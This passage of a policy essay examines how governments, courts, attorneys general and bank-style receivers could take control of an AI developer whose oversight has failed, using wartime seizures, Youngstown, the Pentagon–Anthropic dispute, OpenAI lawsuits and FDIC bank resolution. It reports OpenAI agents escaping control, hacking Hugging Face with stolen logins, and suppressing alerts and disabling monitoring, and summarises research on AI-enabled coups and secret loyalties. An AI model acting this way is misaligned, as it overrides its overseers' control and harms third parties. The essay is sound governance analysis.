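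That autumn, the president of Air Associates, a New Jersey maker of aircraft parts, resisted taking strikers back. The Army occupied the plant at the end of October, the directors replaced him within weeks, and the Army left at the end of December. This takeover did change who ran the company, but only through the Army's pressure on the directors.

The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store chain, went much worse. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied a government order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 Roosevelt put the Commerce Department in charge of Ward's Chicago operations, and when Avery wouldn't leave his office, two soldiers carried him out. Commerce returned the business about two weeks later. Avery kept defying the government, so in late December Roosevelt put the Army in charge of Ward's properties in seven cities. Avery still ran the chain's other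 stores, and his executives refused to cooperate with the Army. A month later a federal judge ruled that the takeover was illegal, because the law covered production and Ward was a retailer. He let the Army stay while the government appealed. The government won the appeal in June 1945, and the Army left in October, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

If an AI developer's staff wanted the soldiers there, a military takeover would resemble the one at North American Aviation. If the staff had just threatened to resign in support of a dismissed chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, it would be more like the one at Montgomery Ward, except that AI researchers can find another job in a day.

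In every wartime case, the Army also went in to keep work going, never to halt something dangerous. Halting a training run would still require willing people, though fewer than running a factory does, perhaps a dozen administrators who know the systems.

### The Steel Seizure case

The wartime law had expired by April 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He wanted to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that he could have used the Taft–Hartley Act to send the workers back for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto. The companies' presidents stayed on as the government's managers while their lawyers sued. According to the text of the case at FindLaw, a district judge barred the takeover and an appeals court suspended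 the judge's order. On 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three.

Judges still use Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson had been Roosevelt's attorney general and had defended the takeover of North American Aviation. He wrote that anyone who has advised a president in anxious times will know that undefined presidential powers hold both practical advantages and grave dangers. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises his three categories, which sort a president's acts by their relation to Congress. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, lies in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and is weakest when the act goes against what Congress has said or implied. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest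 category because Congress had laid down procedures for seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

If a frontier developer's board resigned while its AI agents were running uncontrolled on the internet, a president who wanted to send in the Army would first look for statutory authority. The best candidate still in force is probably section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. It might apply to a developer that refused to supply the Pentagon, if a court accepted that a model counts as an article or a material. But it wouldn't cover a company that hasn't refused an order, even if its board had collapsed.

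Without a statute, the president's lawyers would place the case in the "zone of twilight," since Congress has never considered it. The owners' lawyers would reply that Congress has already rejected such a power. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. A judge could well read that as a refusal. New AI legislation might weaken the president's position further. If Congress created an agency with its own emergency procedure, a president who sent soldiers instead would be in the same legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills.

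But an illegal takeover can last long enough to affect the outcome. The Army ran the Montgomery Ward facilities it had seized for more than four months after a judge ruled against the seizure. If an AI emergency ends within two weeks, the courts may be too late to do more than decide who pays for the damage.

### What the Defense Production Act allows now

The requisition power no longer exists, but the president can still require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when necessary for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Another part of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report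 on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An official could probably use these powers to order a developer to run safety tests for the government, or to order a cloud company to serve the government first. The second order might slow a developer down by leaving less computing power for a worrying training run, but this approach is indirect and untested. The act does not plainly let an official dismiss a director or take over a data centre, and somebody at the company would still have to carry out a compulsory contract.

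Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes extended by a stopgap law that Trump signed in early September. The stopgap's funding runs until 11 December, and the act's extension probably ends then too unless Congress renews it. A pending bill would renew the act for five years.

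The Defense Production Act could lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts but can arguably still place orders under existing ones. A president who faced an AI emergency during a lapse would lack the power that puts him in Jackson's strongest category.

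The opposite worry is that the act is too easy to use. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence to turn a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. They have used it for vaccines, clean energy and minerals, so using it for AI would not be much of a departure.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

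In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, whose models had served defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 it had told the company to drop its limits on military use and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two limits, those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

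At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company three days to remove its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. The *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* called the threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Hegseth never used the act, so no court has decided whether a priority order can force a developer to remove safeguards.

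On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth did use the label, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on unrelated work. Formal designations under two statutes followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

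Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The statute at issue covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems, and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. Michael's four-page memo contained the government's whole case. The Pentagon had warned of hidden access to the models, but it backed away from that claim after Anthropic showed that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

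Anthropic also relied on *Youngstown*, the Steel Seizure case, but lost on that point. Judge Lin held that the company hadn't shown that the president lacked any constitutional power to tell agencies what to stop using. *Youngstown* therefore protects owners fairly well if the government seizes their property, but it may not help them if the government stops doing business with them.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute behind that designation also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal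 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that officials could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions they disliked.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

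A general who took over a failed developer would be under pressure to put its models to use, which is a bad starting point for someone who may have to switch them off. The Pentagon was under the same pressure when it pushed a developer to remove limits. It has a respectable argument that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how a country fights, and that a supplier that can veto particular uses takes some of that decision for itself. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions.

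Even a successor with complete control of Anthropic could halt only the models on the company's own computers, and the Pentagon would have to halt the copies on military networks.

### The National Security Agency's request

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

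In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

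This agency is the part of the military best able to judge a frontier developer's work on this subject. It also knew the company well. In April, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems, the agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports. But its interests are mixed. It protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that only a few people know about. The public can't tell which of those aims lay behind the request. As with the White House's request to OpenAI in June, there is also no formal order to challenge.

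### Public stakes

A government that owned enough voting shares could replace a failed board without using the military. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund, and the Trump administration has held talks about taking stakes in AI companies. Part of the case for public ownership is that the public would share in the profits if AI replaces a great deal of paid work.

Other supporters of state control care more about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that startups can't protect model weights from foreign spies, and that the most powerful systems will need a proper chain of command. He expected the government to take a leading role whether or not anyone had planned it. Armed forces know how to guard a building and vet the people who enter it, but they have less practice at noticing when the AI agents inside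 have found a way out, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

The free-market R Street Institute opposes state ownership. One good reason to be wary is that a government with a large stake loses money when it halts the company. Defenders can answer that a government also suffers the harm from a catastrophe, which ordinary investors mostly don't. But the loss on the shares is immediate and certain, and the catastrophe may never come, so a treasury secretary in an election year would probably give more weight to the shares. Competitors would also wonder whether the government could regulate them fairly while owning a rival.

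For oversight, the terms of a government stake matter more than its size. When the government took about 10% of Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Such a stake is useless for oversight, and at Anthropic it would be useless even without the promise, because the founders' special share outvotes all the others. In the same year, the government got a "golden share" in US Steel, which has almost no financial value but lets the president veto particular decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let a named official halt a training run, or appoint temporary directors if the board lost its quorum. It would cost little, be quick to use, and give the Treasury no stake in the company's revenue.

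A government stake would still give a politician a means of control over a private company. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to closely scrutinize the Pentagon's contracts and investments under Trump, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A stake that the president had negotiated alone might not survive that scrutiny.

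### The risk of a power grab

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, warns that whoever commands the most capable AI might use it to take over a country. Coups have always needed many people, such as soldiers and officials, to carry out orders, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that can do this work would remove the need to persuade people.

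The study identifies three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that others then trust with government or military work. Or a few people could keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking or strategy, to themselves. A military takeover of a developer would add to the first and third dangers because it would put the army and the best models under the same commander.

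Leaving developers alone doesn't remove the risk of a coup. The study lists company leaders among the people who might attempt one, and a founder who controls his own board faces no election or legislature. But a president who already commands the armed forces needs less help from AI to seize power than a founder does.

Fully automated coups are probably some years off, because a coup requires physical actions such as holding the airport and arresting judges, and armies adopt machines slowly. These obstacles offer less protection against surveillance, which needs software more than soldiers and was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused.

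The paper recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that several groups share access to the strongest systems. The September ruling in Washington makes the first recommendation harder to follow, because a developer could lose its defence contracts if training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. In a brief supporting Anthropic, seventeen former national security officials said that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

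### The five tests

| Test | Army takeover | Priority order | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Doubtful without a new statute | Strong while the act is in force, but only to demand work | Strong, within its written terms |
| Working control | Good over buildings, poor over staff who object | Depends on managers who obey | Depends on directors and staff who obey |
| Competence | Good at physical security, unproven at running a developer | Officials must know what to ask for | Depends on the official who holds it |
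| Independence | Free of the company, but wants its models and answers to the president | The same | Free of the company's profits, but not of politics |
| Review and end date | Courts, after weeks or months | Courts; contracts can outlast the act | Only what the terms provide |

Working control would also fade. The California record shows that an installed Claude model doesn't change, and that improving it means training a replacement. An army that seized a developer but lost its researchers would have a working copy of the current model but few people who could repair its faults or build a safer successor.

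Soldiers would be most useful in a smaller role, guarding the data centres and the weights for the first few days. They would take orders from a civilian successor, who would meanwhile persuade the engineers to stay. Congress would have to authorise this in advance and set an end date. The 1943 law is a usable model because its 60-day limit ran from the day production returned to normal, which anyone could check. For an AI developer, the equivalent starting point might be the day the company has a board with a quorum and a tested list of the people who can halt its models.

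## Attorneys general and the courts

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can act against a developer without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. The attorney general has to convince a judge first, which takes longer than sending in soldiers, but few people at a company will openly defy a court order. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have additional power over OpenAI because a charity controls the company.

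### Why a charity answers to the state

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who betray them, and its beneficiaries are usually too scattered to sue, so the attorney general goes to court for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

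Both offices used these powers when OpenAI restructured. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, it agreed to leave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In October 2025 both attorneys general said they would not object to the new plan, and OpenAI made commitments in return. Its commitments to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end alone.

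| Right | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Senior managers every quarter; a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year | None announced |
| Notice of governance changes | 21 days before the Foundation consents | "Advance notice", with no period announced |
| Outside experts | At the Foundation's expense, to review those changes | None announced |
| Going to court | San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes | No special clause announced; ordinary right to sue |

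The 21-day period applies to four decisions: handing control of the company to someone else, changing its mission, weakening the Foundation's right to choose its directors, and moving either headquarters out of California. It doesn't start until Bonta's office has all the material facts. A captured board would find it hard to sell the company over a weekend, but the same rule could delay a rescue. Under the 2025 terms, the merger with Anthropic that OpenAI's directors discussed in November 2023 would have had to wait three weeks, unless Bonta agreed to a shorter period.

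The agreement sets no deadline for telling Bonta that directors have resigned or that agents have escaped. He might learn of such events at the quarterly meetings, but not if the managers are as uninformed as OpenAI's leaders were in June 2026.

Some of the other commitments may matter more in court than the meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A judge could enforce this much more easily than the loose balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. OpenAI also promised that within a year a second director, in addition to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, would serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have met that promise about a month before the deadline.

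Campaigners thought Bonta had settled for too little. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI pressed him to revisit the agreement and to check whether the Foundation's structure provides independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. In a letter that ArcaMax quotes, the coalition also alleged self-dealing over stakes that Altman and others held in Cerebras, a company that does business with OpenAI. Bonta could reopen the matter, because he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights.

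No charity controls Anthropic, and the company has no comparable agreement with a state. It must still obey the consumer protection laws that apply to every business. Bonta said in September 2026 that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

### The states' response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July 2026, and the states first acted to protect the evidence. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had told the company to keep all material related to the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

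California attorney general Rob Bonta's investigation was public by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He served a subpoena in September, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, or in October, according to IBTimes UK. Delaware had also served a subpoena by 2 November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

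Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September he asked for a temporary order forbidding OpenAI to develop new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, which would give an outsider a veto over a developer's research. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI's leaders had practically requested this, since they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

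Uthmeier may have asked the wrong court. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the Florida statute he relied on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI has its headquarters in California. The timing also worked against him, because OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when he filed his motion, and it resumed three days later.

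On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found large identical passages in them (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A month later California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

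### California's case and OpenAI's answer

Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. Neither of his two claims depends on his powers over charities, so he could bring the same claims against a developer that no charity controls.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company actually deliberately removed safeguards from models under test, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

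The state also counts the agents' own deceptions, such as using stolen or false login details, as fraudulent acts by OpenAI, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post that breaks down the claims. If a judge accepts this, a developer will be held responsible for its agents' lies much as it would be for an employee's.

The second claim is public nuisance, the law against conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. It cites several incidents besides Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports an allegation that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, in May and June. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian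 government websites.

OpenAI's best defence to the nuisance claim is probably that it has since fixed the problem, because a judge can stop a nuisance only if it continues or threatens to return. But Bonta notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI told CBS News that its effort since July had been "extensive and transparent" (*California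 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, could resolve that disagreement. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could achieve two things, a fuller account of what happened and an order for better monitoring and safeguards. Unlike the investigators from METR and Redwood, Bonta's lawyers have not agreed to a narrow scope, and can ask who decided on 27 June to let the test continue. A settlement before trial might keep the answers private.

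The suit may also lead developers to disclose less, because Bonta centred his case on a figure that OpenAI itself supplied, more than 80 losses of control. Bonta can reply that OpenAI gave his office the total but refused to give the details, and that the total alone is of little use in preventing the next escape.

### Why the injunction matters more than the fine

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law that it proves. The total depends on what a judge counts as one violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of the two named defendants, California would get $400,000, which is a very small sum for OpenAI.

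| One violation is | Number | Most that two defendants could owe |
|---|---|---|
| An incident OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A recorded action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A Californian misled about safety (hypothetical number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

California judges have used high counts of violations before. In the state's case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, they counted each deceptive communication separately, and the penalty was about $302 million after an appeal. The count could also fall below 80, because OpenAI reported losses of control, and a judge might decide that some of them broke no law.

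A large fine would give every developer a reason to be more careful, but it would leave the same people running the next test under the same rules. An injunction can change those rules, and anyone who knowingly violates it risks punishment for contempt of court.

A court order's usefulness would depend on its wording. Bonta told reporters that he wants an order ensuring that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. An engineer couldn't tell from that wording what to do in an emergency, and a judge would struggle to punish a violation. The state could much more easily prove a breach of an order to keep frontier training off the live internet, or to pause a test when staff can't explain a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI has already adopted both rules voluntarily, and an injunction would stop it from dropping them when they become inconvenient.

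Published accounts of the suit list injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits and civil penalties, but no monitor or receiver. However, the complaint's title also includes "other equitable relief", which leaves the judge some freedom, and section 17203 of the Unfair Competition Law expressly lets a judge appoint a receiver if necessary to prevent unlawful practices. Bonta could therefore ask for much more under the statute he is already suing under.

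### What a judge can order

The orders below run from the mildest to the strongest. The numbered sections belong to Delaware's corporation law, and the times are rough.

| Order | Effect | Who can ask | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Requires or forbids particular acts | An attorney general, or someone the conduct harms | Days for a temporary order; often years for a final one |
| Monitor | An outsider checks compliance and reports to the judge | Usually whoever brought the suit | Weeks at best; often only after a judgment or settlement |
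| Ruling on a disputed board seat or office (section 225) | Settles who is in charge | A shareholder, a director, or an officer whose post is in dispute | Days for a temporary freeze; weeks or months for the ruling |
| Custodian (section 226) | An outsider takes charge of a deadlocked company and keeps it running | A shareholder | Weeks if nobody objects; more than a year in a hard fight |
| Receiver | An outsider takes over, usually to sell the company or wind it up | Creditors or shareholders of an insolvent company; an attorney general under some laws | Days in an emergency; otherwise months |

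A temporary injunction is the only one of these that an attorney general could realistically get in the first weekend of an oversight failure. The judge would want sworn evidence of urgent harm, which is hard to supply from outside the company, so a signed statement from an employee could decide whether the injunction is granted. The order would then bind the company and any officers and employees who know about it, which gives an engineer something to follow when two people claim to be chief executive.

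Courts can take weeks or years to decide whether to appoint a monitor, as two New York cases show. In September 2022 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Donald Trump's family business for fraud. Six weeks later, long before the trial, a judge ordered a monitor to watch its finances. James had also sued the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit, in August 2020. Nearly four years later a judge refused her request for a monitor there, even though a jury had found that the organisation mismanaged its charitable funds. The state's power over a charity evidently doesn't guarantee a quick decision or the remedy it wants.

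Section 225 is useful when a company has two rival boards. The judge decides which directors and officers validly hold their posts, and usually blocks transactions outside the company's routine business until then. The dismissed chief executive in *Klaassen v. Allegro* used this procedure and lost, largely because he had gone along with his removal for months before suing. Anyone who disputes a dismissal should therefore file at once.

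The usual court order freezing a company's affairs during a case could be dangerous at an AI developer because it lets ordinary business continue, including a training run that worries half the board. Whoever applies for the order should ask the judge to pause new training runs, forbid anyone to copy the model weights, and name the people who may halt a model while the case continues.

A custodian helps only with deadlock. Under section 226 the directors must be so divided that they can't act, the shareholders must be unable to end the division, and the business must face irreparable harm. A captured or blind board may not be divided at all, in which case the section wouldn't apply. OpenAI's Foundation can break a tie on the company's board by replacing directors, so a judge would probably refuse to appoint a custodian until the Foundation had failed as well. Even a clear case can be slow.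 The two founders of TransPerfect, a translation company, had fallen out. One of them asked for a custodian in spring 2014, and the judge ordered the appointment in August 2015.

Under Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the state's attorney general can ask a judge to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, and the judge can then appoint a receiver to wind it up. The law covers every corporation chartered in Delaware, including Anthropic. Winding up a solvent developer would scatter the staff who understand its models, so the power is more useful as a threat.

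### Elon Musk as an enforcer

Private parties can also sue a developer, as Musk did when he tried to hold OpenAI to its charitable promises. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) includes claims of fraud, breach of contract and antitrust violations. He sued both as an early backer who said OpenAI had deceived him and as a competitor.

In California, an outsider usually needs the attorney general's permission to sue on a charity's behalf. Attorney General Bonta's office declined to join Musk's case against OpenAI in April 2025 because it did not see how the action served the public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*). A year later, weeks before the trial, OpenAI sent a letter asking California and Delaware to investigate Musk, accusing him of repeatedly trying to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain (Bloomberg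 Law, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*).

Musk's lawsuit did not change who controls OpenAI. He filed it in 2024, and the trial began in spring 2026, months after the two attorneys general had let the restructuring go ahead. When California sued the Foundation and the company created by the restructuring that November, Altman was still chief executive.

The public learned far more about the five days in 2023 from the testimony of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and Nadella in the case than from the summary of OpenAI's own investigation. But the testimony came more than two years too late to help anyone decide who should run the company.

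A rival has the money and the motive to sue, which most people lack. But Musk's AI company would gain from an order that stopped OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI was dangerous, so a judge has reason to be wary of granting him one. An attorney general who brings the same facts to court doesn't have that conflict of interest.

### Judges and attorneys general as successors

A judge has firmer legal authority than a commerce secretary with a doubtful reading of export law or a president without a statute. The judge's orders bind everyone involved until a higher court says otherwise. The judge's working control is weaker, since a judge can use the threat of contempt to make an administrator hand over a password, but not to make a researcher stay in the job. The judge also needs someone to explain which password to ask for.

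Few judges could tell a dangerous training run from a routine one, but they can appoint experts. California Attorney General Rob Bonta can too, but under his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation pays for his experts only when they review the changes that require 21 days' notice. He would have to find other funding for experts to investigate a model's escape.

Judges are about as independent of a developer as anyone can be. Attorneys general are less so, because they run for office and suing a famous company brings publicity. California also has money at stake. The L.A. Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The first promise in Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is that the company will keep its headquarters in California.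 He sued anyway, which is some evidence of his independence, but an order that closed the company for months would be a harder test for his successors.

Courts are best at review. Both sides see most of the evidence, the loser can appeal, and a judge can set an end date for an order or change it as the facts change. But this process takes time, and there may not be enough during a control gap.

Bonta and Jennings could save some of that time by drafting an application for a temporary injunction now and keeping a short list of experts who have no ties to OpenAI or its competitors. Bonta could also ask at his next quarterly meeting who at OpenAI can halt a training run and how to reach them at night.

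## Putting a company under an outside manager

Banking has a more practiced way of replacing a failed board than any other industry. Judges must wait for somebody to bring them a case, but a bank regulator can take control of a bank from its directors on its own initiative, without a hearing. It often does so on a Friday and can have the branches open on Monday under new management.

The outside manager is usually a receiver. Occasionally it is a conservator, who runs the organisation in place of its board while it recovers. For American banks, both jobs normally go to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

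### How a failed bank changes hands

A regulator can appoint a receiver when a bank runs out of money, but also on other legal grounds. *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (Carpenter and Contino, 2023) lists several, including hiding the books from examiners and being in an unsafe condition to do business. A nationally chartered bank can also get a receiver because its board has fewer than five members. If enough directors resigned to bring the board below five, the regulator could appoint the FDIC as receiver the same day, even if the bank had plenty of money.

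When a bank is slowly running out of capital, the FDIC has up to about 90 days to prepare. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes what is in effect a secret auction. FDIC staff visit the bank, meet its directors and collect its accounts, contracts and details of its computer systems. Healthy banks sign confidentiality agreements, study the records online and submit sealed bids, ideally a week or two before the closing date. The FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, which may be liquidation. The directors can keep looking for their own rescue during this time, and the FDIC calls off the sale if they find one.

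On the day of the closure, the authority that licensed the bank first revokes its charter, then closes it, and then appoints the FDIC as receiver, according to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*. FDIC staff then take possession of the premises and records.

Once appointed, the receiver has all the powers that the shareholders, directors and officers had. It can sell the bank's assets without anyone's consent, cancel burdensome contracts (usually within 180 days), ask courts to pause lawsuits for up to 90 days, and undo fraudulent transfers from the previous five years. It can also sue the old directors for gross negligence. Courts generally can't block its work, and no other agency can give it orders. The commerce secretary, the Army and the attorneys general each lack at least one of these powers or protections when dealing with an AI developer.

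If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that takes over the customers and useful assets while the FDIC looks for a buyer. A bridge bank can operate for two years, which the FDIC can extend by up to three more.

Large banks also have to prepare a resolution plan, or "living will", that explains how someone could sell them or wind them up quickly.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 27 March 2023

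Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology startups and held their cash. It had put much of that cash into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

| March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | The bank reveals a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise $2.25 billion |
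| Thursday 9 | Customers withdraw about $42 billion |
| Friday 10 | With about $100 billion more due to leave that day, California closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver |
| Sunday 12 | The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC promise to protect every depositor in full |
| Monday 13 | A bridge bank opens with a new chief executive, Tim Mayopoulos |
| Friday 17 | The bank's parent company, which the FDIC does not control, files for bankruptcy |
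| Sunday 26 | The FDIC agrees to sell all the deposits and about $72 billion of assets to First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina |
| Monday 27 | The branches open as part of First Citizens |

Customers had access to all their money after one weekend, and the bank had a permanent owner two weeks later. The FDIC kept staff by offering them 45 days' work at one and a half times their salary. It estimated the cost to its fund at $20 billion.

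It was less orderly than it looks in the table. The run was so sudden that the FDIC had no chance to look for buyers beforehand, according to the Federal Register notice reproduced by FR Tracker. On the Friday, the FDIC created a different kind of temporary bank, intending to pay off only the insured deposits, but dropped that plan two days later. Guaranteeing everyone's deposits required an exception to the least-cost rule. The Treasury secretary had to approve the exception after consulting the president, and both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had to support it by two-thirds votes. Officials managed all this in a weekend because the law already specified who had to agree.

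When First Republic failed seven weeks later, a little warning helped regulators sell it without first setting up a bridge bank. California closed it on 1 May, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day.

Silicon Valley Bank's living will was not much use. The bank had filed its first one only in December 2022, about three months before it failed. The FDIC has since been rethinking its rule on these plans, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Provides Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) reports that the agency published an update in December 2025.

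### What the supervisors had missed

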